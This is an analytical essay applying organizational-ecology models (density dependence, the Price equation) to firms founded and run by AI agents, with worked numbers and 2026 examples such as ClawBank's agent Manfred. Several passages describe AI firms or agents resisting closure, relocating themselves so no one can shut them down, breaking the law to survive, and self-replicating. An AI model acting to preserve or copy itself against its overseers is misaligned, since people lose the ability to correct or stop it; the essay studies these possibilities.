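# Density dependence and founding rates when AI can create firms almost for free

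## What it means for AI to found a firm for almost nothing

Organizational ecology is a branch of social science that studies organizations as biologists study species, as populations that grow, shrink and change through births and deaths. Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the field its first full statement in 1977. Organizational ecologists suspect that organizations change slowly and with difficulty once founded, so an industry changes mainly because some organizations close and differently built ones open. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes this as the main tenet of the field in its classical form. Most management research instead asks how a given company adapts to its surroundings.

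### Counting restaurants

Hannan and Freeman define an organizational population as "all the organizations within a particular boundary that have a common form" (quoted in Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations*). All the restaurants in one city are an example. Density is the number of organizations in the population at a given time. If the city has 1,000 restaurants on January 1, and 150 open and 140 close during the year, the founding rate is 150 a year. The mortality rate, the chance that an existing restaurant closes within the year, is about 14 percent. Turnover, the sum of foundings and deaths divided by density, is 290 over 1,000, or 29 percent. Density rises only to 1,010, so it can stay nearly constant while many organizations open and close.

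Real restaurants last longer than their reputation suggests. Luo and Stark (2014), in *Only the Bad Die Young*, followed 81,000 independent full-service restaurants in eight western US states between 1992 and 2011. About 17 percent failed in their first year, compared with 19 percent of other service start-ups and the "nine out of ten" of popular belief. The median restaurant lasted about 4.5 years, and the median for those that opened with five or fewer employees was 3.75 years. Ecologists call the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones the liability of newness. In Luo and Stark's data, however, the chance of surviving a given quarter was fairly high in the first year, fell in the second, and only then rose with age. One explanation they cite is that most businesses can survive for a year on the resources they opened with.

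All these rates depend on what an ecologist counts as a founding. Singh and Lumsden report that researchers usually leave out mere attempts and wait for either formal incorporation or an operating entity that takes in inputs and produces goods or services. Luo and Stark date a restaurant's birth from the first quarter in which it had employees. The choice matters little for restaurants, because one that has incorporated and hired cooks rarely goes long without serving food. It matters a great deal for an AI-run firm, meaning a firm in which AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) make the daily decisions, whoever owns it. Such a firm can incorporate in its first weeks and never hire anyone, in which case it would not appear in Luo and Stark's data. So AI may be able to create legal entities for almost nothing but not working businesses.

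### Four costs of founding

The cost of founding a firm has four parts: registration, start-up capital, labor, and the work of winning customers and trust. AI has reduced some of these much more than others.

Registration was never the expensive part of founding a firm in the United States, and the main thing AI agents have removed is the form-filling. Naïve, a start-up that sells AI agents the tools for running a business, charges $249 to form a limited liability company (LLC). According to Naïve's *Introducing /formation*, the fee covers the state filing, a registered agent to receive official mail, the application for an Employer Identification Number (EIN, the federal tax number) and the legal documents. This is trivial for one firm, but a launcher, which here means any person, company or AI system that founds many firms, would pay $249,000 for a thousand. Founders without a US Social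 Security number also still have to wait for an EIN, normally four to eight weeks. doola (2026), which does Naïve's filings, advertises two to six weeks on its faster route.

Founders need less start-up capital for businesses where it used to pay for programmers and software. An online newsletter or a small app now needs computing time, a domain name and a payment account. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cite an AI system that runs for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, but note that other agent set-ups remain very costly to run. A restaurant still needs about as much capital as before, because the lease, the kitchen and the first month's food cost the same.

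Of the costs of founding a firm, AI has reduced labor the most, though it is hard to say by how much. Naïve's selling point is that a coding agent can build a working app in an afternoon. Finishing paid work to a client's standard is harder. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so the current figure is probably higher.

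The evidence that AI cuts the cost of founding a firm is thinnest for winning customers and trust. Singh and Lumsden cite the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that a main reason new organizations die is that they fail to win business from rivals whose clients already know them. An AI agent can write a new firm's advertisements, but other founders' agents can do the same, and no agent can give a new firm a ten-year record of paying suppliers on time. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that could produce blog posts for almost nothing but could not attract readers as easily. It published more than 2,000 posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post.

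### What agents could do by late 2026

In 2026, several companies made it possible for AI agents to order incorporation. In April, doola (2026) opened its service to agents. The agent gathered the details of a Wyoming LLC in conversation, then gave the founder a payment link. By August, doola had built the service into Naïve's platform and announced that agents there could form LLCs and C corporations (the ordinary US form for companies that sell shares to investors) in all 50 states, for founders inside and outside the US. It described this as its first partnership in which an agent, rather than the founder, forms the entity.

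Naïve's own instructions require more human involvement than that phrase suggests. Every founder must first pass an identity check. The agent submits a company name, a state, an industry code and a description (the sample filing is for a "Faceless YouTube business"), and a human operator pays the fee on a checkout page before the filing goes to doola. Naïve says an AI agent can legally form a company if a verified human or legal entity is the filing principal. Naïve also focuses its instructions on LLCs and warns users not to assume that other types are available, which seems hard to reconcile with the promise of C corporations everywhere. Both accounts come from the companies selling the service, and neither includes the number of firms that agents have formed through it.

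In May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds legal and financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company, obtained an EIN, and held an insured US bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said this was the first time "to the company's knowledge" that an agent had completed the legal formation of its own corporation (Griffin, 2026, *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*). Manfred was also meant to trade cryptocurrency, but Conder acknowledged that this feature was not yet working.

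Griffin accepts that the agent completed the whole process, but adds that under US law only a person or a registered entity can own a company or be held liable for it, which is why Manfred still has a human developer behind it. Bank accounts work the same way. Meow, a San Francisco start-up, lets an agent form a company and open its bank account from one typed instruction, as the Miami Herald reported, but Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* states that the legal account holder is still the human or the verified company. The public evidence for Manfred is ClawBank's own statement. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* hedges its report with "allegedly" and "supposedly". Griffin cites no state filing and does not identify who signed the papers or whose identity the bank checked. The EIN that the coverage emphasizes is weak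 evidence, because it is a tax number and the state filing is what creates a corporation. Manfred's company is believable, since paying customers can order nearly all the same steps from Naïve or Meow. The claim that no human did any of the steps, which would make the company a first, is unconfirmed.

A deal a few weeks later showed more clearly who sets the aims. Two incorporated ClawBank agents negotiated and signed a contract with each other for the design of a logo. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, which attributes the account to the companies involved, the agents worked out the scope, price and deadline, but Conder had given them their single goal of finding another legal entity and buying or selling something. Legislators may loosen companies' ties to humans. In November 2026, Delaware lawmakers were considering whether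 to let AI agents manage companies on a trial basis, as Quinn (2026) explains in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The proposed entity could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*.

On this evidence, an agent in late 2026 could carry out nearly every step of registering a firm, while people still proved their identity, paid and took responsibility for the result. That is enough for mass founding, because one verified person can be responsible for many firms. Naïve, for example, recommends "a fleet of single-purpose LLCs" and a "disposable" LLC for risky experiments. Platforms such as Polsia already work in a similar way, using AI agents to start and run small businesses for their customers.

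### Traits that keep a firm going

A launcher who founds hundreds of firms will copy them from a template, which consists of the model, prompts, code and settings that determine how the firm works. Copies of one template share its features, and templates differ, so some features can become more common than others. Ecologists call this selection when it happens because firms with the feature survive or get copied more often, and drift when it happens by chance.

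A self-perpetuating trait is a feature that makes a firm more likely to survive or be copied, whether or not it serves the firm's owners or customers. A firm can have such a trait even if no human or machine wants the firm to last.

Holding back reserves is the mildest case. Two AI-run firms from the same launcher might be alike except that one pays out its whole profit every month and the other is instructed to keep three months of running costs in the bank. A bad quarter would then close only the first. If the launcher copies whichever firms survive, the instruction spreads, even though the launcher never compared the two policies. Some reserve is good for the owner too, but beyond a certain point the extra money sits idle while still helping the firm survive. Qu and colleagues foresee self-funding agents that keep reserves as a buffer against bad luck and failed tasks.

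The interests diverge sooner when a firm resists closure. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes agents that could move or restart themselves on other computers, so that no single person could easily shut them down, and that might carry on after their operator lost interest. A firm could get a similar effect by renewing its own registration, prepaying its hosting for years, or signing contracts with ruinous exit fees. Manfred's account on X declared "I do not need permission to exist", but that statement does not itself make Manfred harder to close. La Nación's *Por primera vez dos agentes de IA negociaron, firmaron y ejecutaron* recounts a warning about an extreme case from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. After Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal form for companies run by AI, Harari replied that such companies would be hard to deter from breaking the law if that secured their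 survival, since prison means nothing to them.

The third case, funding copies of itself, already exists in a crude form. Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network, gives each AI agent a tradable crypto token. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes the rules. Once the total value of an agent's token reaches a threshold, 500,000 dollars at the time, the agent can produce two "child" agents. If the value drops below a floor, the agent "dies" and its remaining funds go to its parent. These agents are not registered companies and the experiment is partly a game, but it shows that copying can depend only loosely on usefulness. An agent gets copied because people buy its token, and they may buy because the agent does something valuable or because they expect others to buy after them.

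### Three views of what follows

There are three views of what will happen if founding becomes this cheap. The first is that crowding and scarce trust will still limit the number of firms, much as the field's standard model predicts. In that model, the first organizations of a kind make it familiar and accepted, and later ones compete for the same resources. The second is that faster turnover will speed up selection, because more births and deaths per year give self-perpetuating traits more chances to spread. The third is that faster turnover will weaken selection, because there will be many short-lived copies and most will die of accidents unrelated to their traits.

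Some writers have suggested that cheap copying will make firms evolve quickly. The essay *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI firms will be "selected-for at unprecedented speed", because software can be copied and merged in ways people cannot. A LessWrong post, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, describes hypothetical agents that earn enough to cover their own costs and pass better tools and strategies to the next generation. Both are thought experiments and don't use counts of actual firms.

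Someone who expects crowding can agree with either of the other two views on turnover, because the number of firms may stay flat, like the restaurants in the example, while the firms themselves change every month. The crowding view depends on whether customers, trust and verified owners stay scarce when everything else gets cheap. It also depends on which firms are counted, since a million registered shells that never seek a customer don't crowd other firms.

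The two views of selection disagree about why firms die and what their copies inherit. If an AI-run firm closes because it kept no reserves, its death removes a trait. But if it closes because the launcher stopped paying for the whole batch, or because a platform banned every account at once, its death removes no particular trait. What copies inherit is also an open question. A launcher that copies its surviving firms, including any changes they have picked up, lets a useful quirk build up over many copyings, whereas one that returns to the original template each time loses the quirk, however many firms it founds.

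## The view that crowding and trust would still limit the number of firms

Density dependence, the standard model in organizational ecology, predicts that if founding a firm became a hundred times easier, the number of firms would rise by much less than a hundredfold.

### Why founding rises with density and then falls

Carroll, one of the model's main developers, reviews it in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (1996). The first of its two forces is legitimation, the process by which a kind of organization comes to be taken for granted. When car manufacturing was new, investors were wary, suppliers and customers had to learn what a car maker was, and suitable workers were hard to find. Each additional manufacturer made the next one easier to found, but the effect shrank from a large one for the tenth car maker to almost nothing for the three-hundredth, because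 by then the business already looked normal.

The other force is competition. Two labor unions can be friendly members of the same federation, but a worker who joins one is no longer available to the other. Ecologists call this diffuse competition because it arises from sharing limited resources, even when no organization is trying to beat another. Doubling the number of organizations from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of possible rival pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. Competition therefore hardly matters at first and later rises steeply.

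Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, put the two forces into one formula for the founding rate, F, when N organizations exist:

F(N) = κ · N^α · exp(γN²)

Here κ stands for everything except density that makes founding easier or harder, such as costs, wages and laws. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures legitimation, which raises the founding rate by smaller and smaller steps as density grows. The coefficient γ, a small negative number, measures competition. Because γ multiplies N², competition has little effect in a small population but outweighs legitimation in a large one. The founding rate peaks where the two effects balance, at N = √(α/(−2γ)).

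Mortality has the opposite shape, falling while legitimation is growing and rising once competition outweighs it. A common formula for the mortality rate is exp(θ₁N + θ₂N²), with θ₁ negative and θ₂ positive. The population settles at the density where foundings per year equal deaths per year.

In 1989 Carroll and Hannan added a further effect, density delay, in which firms founded in a crowded market have higher mortality for the rest of their lives, even if the crowding later eases. This may be because new firms find too few resources to set up properly, or because they have to take the poor market positions that older firms have left. *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004) describes a 1996 study by Anand Swaminathan that separated the two explanations. He found that scarce resources raised mortality only early in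 life, while a poor position raised it permanently, because a firm can improve its skills more easily than its place in the market.

Crowding could instead leave the survivors unusually tough by quickly killing the weakest newcomers, an idea known as "trial by fire". Of the 34 tests of density delay that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list, only two support trial by fire, one on US trade associations and one on Pennsylvania telephone companies. Carroll thought that density delay might be the most robust part of the model.

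### 150 years of labor unions

Hannan and Freeman tested the founding formula on national labor unions in the United States. They used government lists and labor histories to trace 633 unions between 1836 and 1985. They excluded unions formed by merger or breakaway, which left 479 foundings. The busiest years were 1897 and 1903, with 19 foundings each, but density did not peak until 1954, at 211 unions. They then estimated how the time between foundings varied with the number of existing unions, the number of foundings the year before, and outside conditions such as immigration.

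In their fullest model, α is 0.423 and γ is −0.000021, so the founding rate peaked at about 100 unions. The rate there was more than five times the rate in an almost empty population and about twice the rate with ten unions. At 211 unions it had fallen back to roughly its level at 20. Imitation had a similar pattern. More foundings in one year encouraged foundings in the next, up to roughly 15, and discouraged them beyond that.

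The crowding view depends on the negative γ, because without it the formula has no real cap. Hannan and Freeman also fitted a simpler version, κ·N^α, in which the founding rate keeps rising with density but at a slowing pace, and estimated α at 0.286. If that version were right and mortality stayed constant, a hundredfold rise in κ would multiply the number of unions by more than 600, since the extra unions would themselves make founding easier. Adding the competition term improved the fit by far more than chance would explain (a chi-squared statistic of 21.9 on one degree of freedom, where the usual threshold is 3.8), so the union data strongly favor a founding rate that eventually falls as density rises.

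The limit on the number of unions did not limit their size, since the number levelled off about 40 years before union membership began to grow very rapidly. But a union could also survive while staying small. The International Association of Siderographers, a union of skilled printers of currency and stock certificates, never had more than 300 members and still existed after 86 years.

Hannan and Freeman inferred a carrying capacity, the largest number of organizations that a society can sustain, of about 340 unions. This figure deserves less weight than the shape of the curve. It is the density at which the estimated effect of crowding cancels the whole effect of legitimation, but a population stops growing when foundings equal deaths, which can happen at a much lower density. The actual number of unions stopped growing about a third below the estimate, and Hannan and Freeman suggest that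 disbandings and mergers also depend on density. In separate work they found that disbandings had a U-shaped relationship with density.

### Other populations

*Dynamics of Organizational Populations* (Hannan and Carroll, 1992) applied the model to seven populations: unions, US brewers from 1633 to 1988, life insurers, banks, and newspapers in Argentina, Ireland and San Francisco. In Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes's tabulation, all seven have both the U-shaped mortality curve and density delay.

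If good years for foundings tend to follow other good years for reasons unrelated to density, the usual estimates of density's effect look more certain than they are. Barron and Hannan (1991), in *Autocorrelation and Density Dependence in Organizational Founding Rates*, reanalyzed six populations with a method that allows for this. They found such a correlation between years in five of the six. Foundings still rose and then fell as density increased in most of them, though not in all.

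Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes count 71 tests of the mortality curve, of which eight significantly contradict it. Another dozen or so also fail to support it, though without reaching statistical significance, so roughly seven in ten support the curve. The tests also overlap, with five of them on US labor unions alone. Carroll attributes most contrary results to data that start too late, after the early years in which legitimation has its effect. This is plausible for a study of Californian airlines that covers only 1979 to 1984. It doesn't explain the result for German car makers, which contradicts the model even though the data go back to 1885.

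Bogaert, Boone and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational form emergence*, combined studies of foundings and found that legitimation has a positive effect on average, but that the size of the effect differs widely between populations. It tends to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries, which they link to tangible products and simple goals. AI-run firms would mostly be for-profit, but their first products are intangible, such as newsletters and apps, so this finding does not settle how strong the effect would be for them. Some populations do not follow the founding curve at all. *Analyzing Unexpected Density Dependence Effects on Organizational Births*, a study of New York life insurers from 1842 to 1904, offers six possible reasons for such results and notes that researchers had tested only a few of them.

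### Objections to the model

Density is a strange measure of whether people take something for granted, since a count of unions doesn't show what workers, employers or judges thought of them. Carroll answers that nobody can survey the attitudes of people who lived a century ago, and that inferring legitimation from its predicted effects is a sensible second best. He would also separate this kind of legitimation from legal approval, which he would treat as a control variable. Prohibition, for example, closed down US brewing regardless of whether drinkers took breweries for granted.

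This reply is incomplete, because anything that makes early organizations help later ones would produce the same rising curve. Hannan and Freeman list some of the alternatives. Existing organizations may be the only places where future founders can learn how to run one, and a larger population has more people with contacts and experience. The rising part of the curve is therefore good evidence that early organizations help later ones, but weaker evidence that they do it by becoming familiar. This matters for AI-run firms because software can copy know-how, but a new kind of firm would still have to become accepted.

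The union data also cover only one rise and decline in density, so anything else that changed between 1836 and 1985 could have shaped the founding curve. Hannan and Freeman tried adding real wages, business failures, national income, building permits, railroad construction, patents and investment, and none of these removed the density effect. They also let the founding rate differ between three periods. After 1955, when the two main union federations merged, foundings ran at about half the rate that density alone would imply. Evidence from other populations is a better answer to this objection, because those populations rose and levelled off at different times and so did not share one sequence of events.

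Mortality studies face a version of the same problem. Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput argued in 1991 that organizations differ in ways researchers can't see. If the frail ones die first, average mortality falls as a young population ages, while density is rising. The falling part of the U-shaped mortality curve would then have nothing to do with legitimation. Hannan and his colleagues disputed this. Carroll adds that later tests, which control for the size of organizations and industries, still find density dependence, but those controls cover only the differences researchers can measure.

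The model also can't explain collapses. The number of US car makers dropped from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. In simulations, the number of firms rises to a plateau and stays there, and density delay is usually too weak to produce such a steep fall. Some populations also recover. The United States had 43 brewers in 1983 and more than 400 in 1995, largely because of microbreweries and brewpubs. Carroll suggests that these were new kinds of brewery that had to win acceptance of their own.

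*Better Together* (Lander and Heugens, 2017) combined studies of foundings and failures and found that density effects vary with the age of the population, the historical era, how far society approves of the kind of organization, and how clear the category is. This gives some support to critics who thought density alone was too simple. *Revisiting "Traits to Rates" After 25 Years* (2019) found that, outside the field, the theory had limited impact on how researchers study foundings. I still expect the general shape of density dependence to hold for most kinds of business.

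### Founding made a hundred times easier

Suppose that α is 0.5 and γ is −0.000001 (−10⁻⁶). The founding rate then peaks at √(0.5/0.000002), or 500 firms. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that mortality, μ, does not depend on density. The population settles where κ·N^α·exp(γN²) equals μN. With these values this means

κ/μ = √N · exp(N²/1,000,000)

If κ/μ is 28.7, the population settles at 500 firms. At a mortality of 0.1 deaths per firm per year, 50 firms open and 50 close each year, so turnover is 20 percent.

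If κ rises a hundredfold while mortality stays the same, κ/μ becomes 2,870 and the population settles at about 2,040 firms, rather than the 50,000 that proportional growth would give. The founding rate at first jumps from 50 to 5,000 a year, and the population reaches about 1,800 within the first year. By then, crowding holds back almost all further founding. Another hundredfold rise in κ would take the population only to about 2,930.

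When the number of firms is stable, foundings equal deaths, so turnover is twice the mortality rate whatever κ is. Easier founding by itself therefore gives four times as many firms and four times as many foundings, but turnover returns to 20 percent after the initial surge. It stays higher only if firms also die faster.

If κ and μ both rise a hundredfold, κ/μ is unchanged and the population stays at 500. But 5,000 firms now open and 5,000 close each year, so the average firm lasts about five weeks.

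| | Firms | Foundings per year | Turnover per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 50 | 20% |
| Founding 100 times easier | 2,040 | 204 | 20% |
| Founding 100 times easier, mortality 100 times higher | 500 | 5,000 | 2,000% |
| Founding 100 times easier, mortality 200 times higher | 190 | 3,800 | 4,000% |

Cheap founding could reduce the number of firms if it made them so disposable that mortality rose by more than founding did, as the last row shows. The theory limits the number of firms but not their turnover.

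The figure of 2,040 firms is an extrapolation, since it is about four times the density at the founding peak and the union data extend only to about twice their peak. At 2,040 firms, crowding cuts the founding rate by more than 98 percent. If the exponent contained N instead of N², with the peak still at 500, a hundredfold rise in κ would lead to about 4,060 firms, which is twice as many but still far below 50,000. The assumption of constant mortality probably makes the 2,040 figure too high, since mortality that rises with density would hold the population below it.

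The result is much more sensitive to γ. If AI made founding a hundred times easier and γ a hundred times smaller, the population would settle at about 17,500 firms. With no crowding at all, the number would go from 824 to about 8.2 million. The crowding view is therefore mainly a claim that each new firm still takes something scarce from the others, which is the effect γ measures.

### What AI would change in the formula

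The clearest effect of cheap founding is to raise κ. But if most of the real cost of starting a firm is winning customers and trust, free paperwork and cheap coding might raise κ severalfold, though not a hundredfold.

AI could raise or lower firm mortality. An owner who has put little money or time into a company can drop it after a slow month, but a firm with no wages or rent can also survive on very few sales. A restaurant that loses half its customers usually has to close, while an AI-run newsletter that loses half its readers might carry on for years because nobody bothers to switch it off. I suspect deaths would rise overall, because many founders will abandon experiments, but that would depend on how the cost of running a firm compares with the cost of replacing it.

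The legitimation effect, α, probably gets weaker. Early organizations help later ones partly because founders learn the trade inside them, but a launcher that copies firms from a template gets the know-how with the copy. AI-run firms may also skip the slow early stage because customers may not know that software runs them. Someone who buys a phone case from an AI-run online shop, for example, may see it as an ordinary online shop. The population of online shops is already accepted and crowded, so the new firm would start on the falling side of the curve.

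Most of the disagreement is likely to be about γ. An AI-run firm needs little capital and doesn't compete for employees or office space, which suggests weaker crowding. But it does compete for customers' attention and money, and AI does not obviously increase either as fast as it increases the number of sellers. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes report that organizations compete harder the more alike they are. Among Manhattan hotels, for instance, competition was strongest between those with similar prices, sizes and locations. Copies of one template, such as a thousand copies of the same logo-design business, would therefore compete more directly than firms usually do. Distance also weakens competition between human-founded firms, but it gives online firms little protection. Carroll reports that European car makers gained acceptance from the industry's growth in neighboring countries but competed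 mainly with makers at home.

AI-run firms might affect human-run ones the way industrial unions affected craft unions in Hannan and Freeman's study. Craft unions organized a single occupation, while industrial unions organized everyone at a workplace. Growth in the number of industrial unions lowered the founding rate of craft unions, but the number of craft unions had no effect on the founding of industrial ones. Similarly, if AI-run firms can sell at prices that human founders can't match, they could keep people from founding businesses while being little affected by human competition. This is a guess by analogy, and the effect would be limited to trades in which both kinds of firm sell the same thing.

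Density delay suggests that mass founding would hurt the firms it creates. If a launcher starts a thousand firms in one month, all of them are founded at high density, and if the union and brewery results carry over, they would have higher mortality throughout their lives. But the effect requires firms to live long enough for density to change, and a firm that lasts five weeks dies at about the same density at which it was founded. Density delay would matter most when a boom is followed by a lull, because long-lived firms from the boom would keep dying at a high rate after density had fallen.

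### Whether one bad firm would discredit the others

In the standard model, every new organization adds to the legitimacy of its kind however it behaves, so a corrupt union adds as much as an honest one. This assumption may be good enough for unions, which workers and employers knew individually, but it seems a poor one for AI-run firms, which customers could not easily tell apart. If a few of them took payments and disappeared, customers might avoid them all, and then adding more firms would reduce trust.

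Copying makes such spillovers more likely. In their economics survey *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that when many firms use the same agent, their mistakes are correlated and do not average out. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. One human owner's fraud is weak evidence about other owners, but if a thousand firms are built from one template, a serious fault in one is good evidence about the rest, and customers can reasonably distrust them all.

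Customers can do this only if they know which firms share a template. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that let people hold each other to account, and that such systems would have to be built. Without reliable records of who launched each firm, customers would have to trust or distrust AI-run firms as a group, rather than avoid one bad launcher and keep dealing with the others. But agents might erase or fake these records, and keeping them too long can shut out a firm for a single accident.

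Research on older professions gives a little support to the idea that an unclear category hurts everyone in it. Bogaert, Boone and Carroll (2010), in *Organizational form emergence and competing professional schemata of Dutch accounting, 1884–1939*, studied a period when rival professional associations disagreed about what an accountant was, and found that this blurring slowed the acceptance of accounting firms. The precedent is only partial, because the obstacle was confusion rather than scandal. "AI-run firm" is at least as blurry a category, ranging from a human's shop with an automated helpdesk to a company where no human works.

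Distrust would lower the limit on the number of firms. If it spread quickly, it might prevent a large population of firms from forming, though it would not stop anyone from registering companies.

### A few large firms instead of many small ones

Cheap AI labor may also reduce the need to found new firms. Economists since the 1930s have asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything, and the usual answer is that large organizations are hard to coordinate. Managers can pass on only part of what they know, and employees may shirk when no one is watching. Hadfield and Koh argue that these human limits might not apply to AI agents, which can share information almost instantly and can, at least in principle, be designed not to shirk.

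Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge, combining their capabilities, or split up. As AI reduces the cost of keeping very different capabilities in one firm, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that work across many industries. Hadfield and Koh also mention a feedback loop in which a firm's agents produce data as they work, the data improve the agents, and the firm can copy the improvement to all its agents at once, so the largest firm keeps getting better. All of this is theory, and they present it as open questions.

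The technology that makes founding cheap would also make expansion cheap. A launcher with a good logo-design agent could found a hundred logo companies, or run one company with a hundred times the computing power. Running one company avoids a hundred sets of filings and lets one reputation serve every sale. The main reason to found many is that legally separate companies can limit the damage if something goes wrong. A single business might therefore appear in the register as hundreds of companies, and the number of registered companies would grow rapidly while control was concentrating.

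Organizational ecologists have seen the number of firms fall while an industry grows. Barron (1999), in *The Structuring of Organizational Populations*, built models of founding, failure and growth in which the number of organizations peaks and then declines while their combined size keeps increasing. But concentration doesn't have to drive out small firms. Carroll describes research on newspapers, wine and brewing in which a few large firms compete for the middle of the market and leave openings at the edges, where specialists then found more firms and survive longer. The likeliest outcome of easier coordination may be a few very large firms surrounded by many small ones, and researchers could not distinguish this from ordinary crowding by looking at the density of the whole population.

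A limit on the number of firms also doesn't determine which firms exist. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If buyers can't reliably identify machines that are unusually good at copying themselves, those machines take over, and the output left for people falls to zero. The machines still draw on limited resources, but those resources don't go to the firms that serve customers best.

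### A minimum population for growth

Crowding sets an upper limit, but cooperation among AI agents could also set a lower one. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modeled populations of AI agents that try together to add new members. Their equation for the population N is

τ · dN/dt = N · [a·p(N) − μ]

where τ is the time one attempt takes, p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, a is the average number of agents added per existing agent after a success (their κ, unrelated to the one above), and μ is the fraction lost during the attempt. The population grows when p(N) is greater than μ/a and shrinks when it is smaller. If cooperation makes larger groups more successful, p(N) increases with N, and there is a critical size below which the population dies out and above which it takes off. Biologists call this a strong Allee effect.

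In their illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to break even. Each doubling of the group reduces the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4 percent, so the group breaks even at about 463 agents. These numbers are invented, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If cooperation helped twice as much, the threshold would fall to about 86 agents.

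The standard density model has no minimum size that a population of firms must reach before it can grow. With α below 1, the number of foundings per existing firm is highest when there are few firms, so with constant mortality even a tiny population grows. Hannan and Freeman estimated α at 0.423 for unions. A minimum would appear only if foundings rose more than proportionally with the number of firms (α above 1), or if mortality fell sharply as the first firms joined. AI-run firms might meet the first condition if they mainly sold to one another or shared tools and customers, but there's no evidence yet that they do.

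Crawley and Tanaka hold the number of agents added per existing agent constant, which assumes that resources never run short, though they note that it should vary with population size where scarcity matters. Once a population starts growing in their model, it therefore never stops, as it would in the density model. The two models can be combined. If γ in the density formula stays at −0.000001, α is 1.5 and κ/μ is 0.1, the population dies out below about 100 firms and otherwise levels off at about 1,090. If founding becomes a hundred times easier, the upper limit rises only to about 2,490, but the lower one disappears, so a single firm is enough to start the population growing.

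## The view that faster turnover speeds up selection

In the earlier example, crowding holds the population at 500 firms whether 50 or 5,000 are founded each year. Suppose one new firm in 10,000 has a feature that makes launchers copy it more often. At 50 foundings a year, such a firm appears about once in 200 years, and at 5,000 about once in two. The feature then spreads over many rounds of founding and closing, which also happen a hundred times faster at the higher rate. Software also helps selection, because a copied program keeps its features more exactly than a new firm's employees keep the habits of an old firm's.

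*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the case for AI systems in general, arguing that selection depends on the number of generations, not years, and that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes. Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and later individuals can resemble earlier ones without reproduction. For example, web browser developers imitated their most popular rivals, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

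### The Price equation

George Price worked on the Manhattan Project and at Bell Laboratories before he turned to evolutionary theory in London. There he derived an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that simplifies to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is how much of a trait a firm has, such as the months of running costs it keeps in reserve. Δz̄ is the change in the average z over all firms from one generation to the next. A firm's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number.

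The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when firms with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference. The transmission term, E(w·Δz), is the average over all firms of w times Δz, the difference in the trait between a firm and its copies. Multiplying by w gives more weight to firms with more copies. The term is zero if every copy matches its original.

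For example, five firms might hold 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 months of reserves, an average of 2, and leave 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 copies. The average number of copies is 1, so w equals each firm's number of copies. The product wz averages 2.8, and subtracting the average reserve of 2 gives a selection term of 0.8. If each copy also holds half a month less than its original, the transmission term is −0.5, and the average reserve rises by only 0.3 months, to 2.3.

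Price also showed that the selection term equals β·Var(z), where Var(z) is the variance of the trait and β is the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait. In the example, β is 0.4 and the variance is 2, which again gives 0.8. If all five firms held the same reserve, the variance would be zero and so would selection, however many firms opened and closed. The same is true if a launcher founds 10,000 identical firms. Faster turnover can speed up selection only if templates differ or if copies pick up changes and pass them on to their own copies.

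Critics have likened the Price equation to a footballer's answer that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing on its own, because it follows from the definitions, but he values it as an exact definition of selection. Economists can also use it to account for change in an industry. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* applies it to firms, separating selection from the rest of the change, which it calls the innovation effect. But the equation doesn't explain why some firms leave more copies than others, which we would need to know to forecast which AI-run firms will spread.

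### Ninety-four generations

Suppose that 1 percent of firms have some trait, that copies always keep it, and that a firm with the trait leaves 1.05 copies for every copy that a firm without it leaves. The ratio of firms with the trait to firms without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5 percent each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after n generations, where

n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94

The change is hard to notice for a long time. After 50 generations, only about 10 percent of firms have the trait. How long the 94 generations last depends on the generation time, which is the average time from a firm's founding to the founding of its copies.

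| Generation time | Time until half of firms have the trait |
|---|---|
| Five years | 470 years |
| One year | 94 years |
| Five weeks | 9 years |
| One week | 1.8 years |

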